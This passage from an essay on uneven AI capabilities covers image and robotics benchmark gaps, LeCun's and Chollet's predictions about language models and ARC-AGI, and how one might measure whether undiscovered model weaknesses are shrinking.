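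Progress has been less even on images. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, text accuracy rose by five points, but accuracy on questions about images rose only from 58.1% to 58.7%. Many models still answered only 30–40% of object-counting questions correctly. Image-generation models improved substantially, from 22.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image to 54.8% for Gemini 3 Pro Image. Santelmo and colleagues mention drawing a clock that shows a requested time as a known image-generation failure. Their tests don't include GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4, which may do better.

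Newer models still have trouble handling objects. In November 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis had nine models write code to control a simulated humanoid robot. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine earned full marks for finding their way around a warehouse, but none got any laundry into a washing machine. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71 out of 100 overall, compared with 46.1 for GPT-6 Astra, so the overall score rose quickly while the laundry score stayed at zero.

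Some of these failures may also come from the software around the model. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, better controls, with no change to the model, raised Astra's success at standing three bottles upright from five out of ten attempts to ten out of ten.

### Predictions that a gap would last

In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, predicted that a model trained only on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves the object on it, however powerful the model became. He believed that no text explains this because it is too obvious. By early 2023, chatbots were correctly answering what happens to the object.

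The argument has two premises: that no text states the fact, and that a model can't learn a fact from text that doesn't state it. The second premise is weaker, because stories and manuals are full of trays, carts and trains that carry things along, and learning to predict such text can teach a model the general pattern. A single right answer doesn't prove that a model learned the pattern, because the interview put the example into text. A better test would include variants such as a lamp that hangs above the table and stays where it is when the table moves.

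LeCun's broader concern still has some support. The car wash question also depends on an obvious physical fact that people seldom write down, and most models got it wrong four years later. But he was wrong to infer from such gaps that a particular one could never close.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, made a wider prediction in a podcast interview, calling large language models a dead end on the way to AGI (Afifi-Sabet, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). Results on ARC-AGI-1 seemed to support him for a long time. The winner of its first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by brute-force search. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% that year. Leading models now reach 98.5%.

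The sceptics were partly right. According to the foundation, models without extended reasoning were still doing poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, so scaling up next-token pretraining had not closed the gap. But the sceptics also assumed that language models would keep working in much the same way, and developers instead trained them to reason at length before answering. Chollet's claim about AGI remains open, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has reached AGI.

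ARC Prize wrongly expected AI to need many more actions than people, even in games the AI could solve. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize notes that brute-force programs still need many more, so its mistake was assuming that a successful AI would explore like those programs.

### Are there fewer unlisted weaknesses?

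A critic could accept that the blind spots described so far have closed, but argue that developers fix only the failures people have found and leave unknown ones untouched. The history of ARC-AGI gives this argument only limited support. As models improved, the designers made ARC-AGI-2 harder to solve by brute force and then switched to games, on which leading models began below 1%. But every version was meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026), so a low starting score shows that such tasks still existed but not how many there were.

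The students' questions are better evidence, because most were probably not well known when the newer models were trained. GPT-5.5 never solved 11 of the text questions, down from 19 for GPT-5, and the newer Gemini model never solved 10, down from 25 for the older one. If developers had only corrected publicised examples, the newer models should have improved little on these questions, so the gains evidently came from broader corrections or general improvement.

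This evidence is limited because the students had typed their questions into chatbots, whose developers may train on conversations, and because many of the questions resemble familiar failures such as counting letters. More importantly, a list of failures from 2025 can't reveal weaknesses that a newer model has acquired since. Correcting one error can also introduce the opposite one, such as inferring hidden requirements where there are none.

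A falling jaggedness index, such as the one Morris and colleagues calculated for two Gemini models, can't show whether blind spots are closing either, because it covers only tasks already on the list. A direct test would ask a new class of students each year to find failures in that year's models, with the same instructions and amount of time. Two halves of the class could search separately, and testers could rerun every submission to remove chance failures. Researchers could then use the overlap between the two halves' lists to estimate how many weaknesses both had missed, and compare the estimates from year to year.
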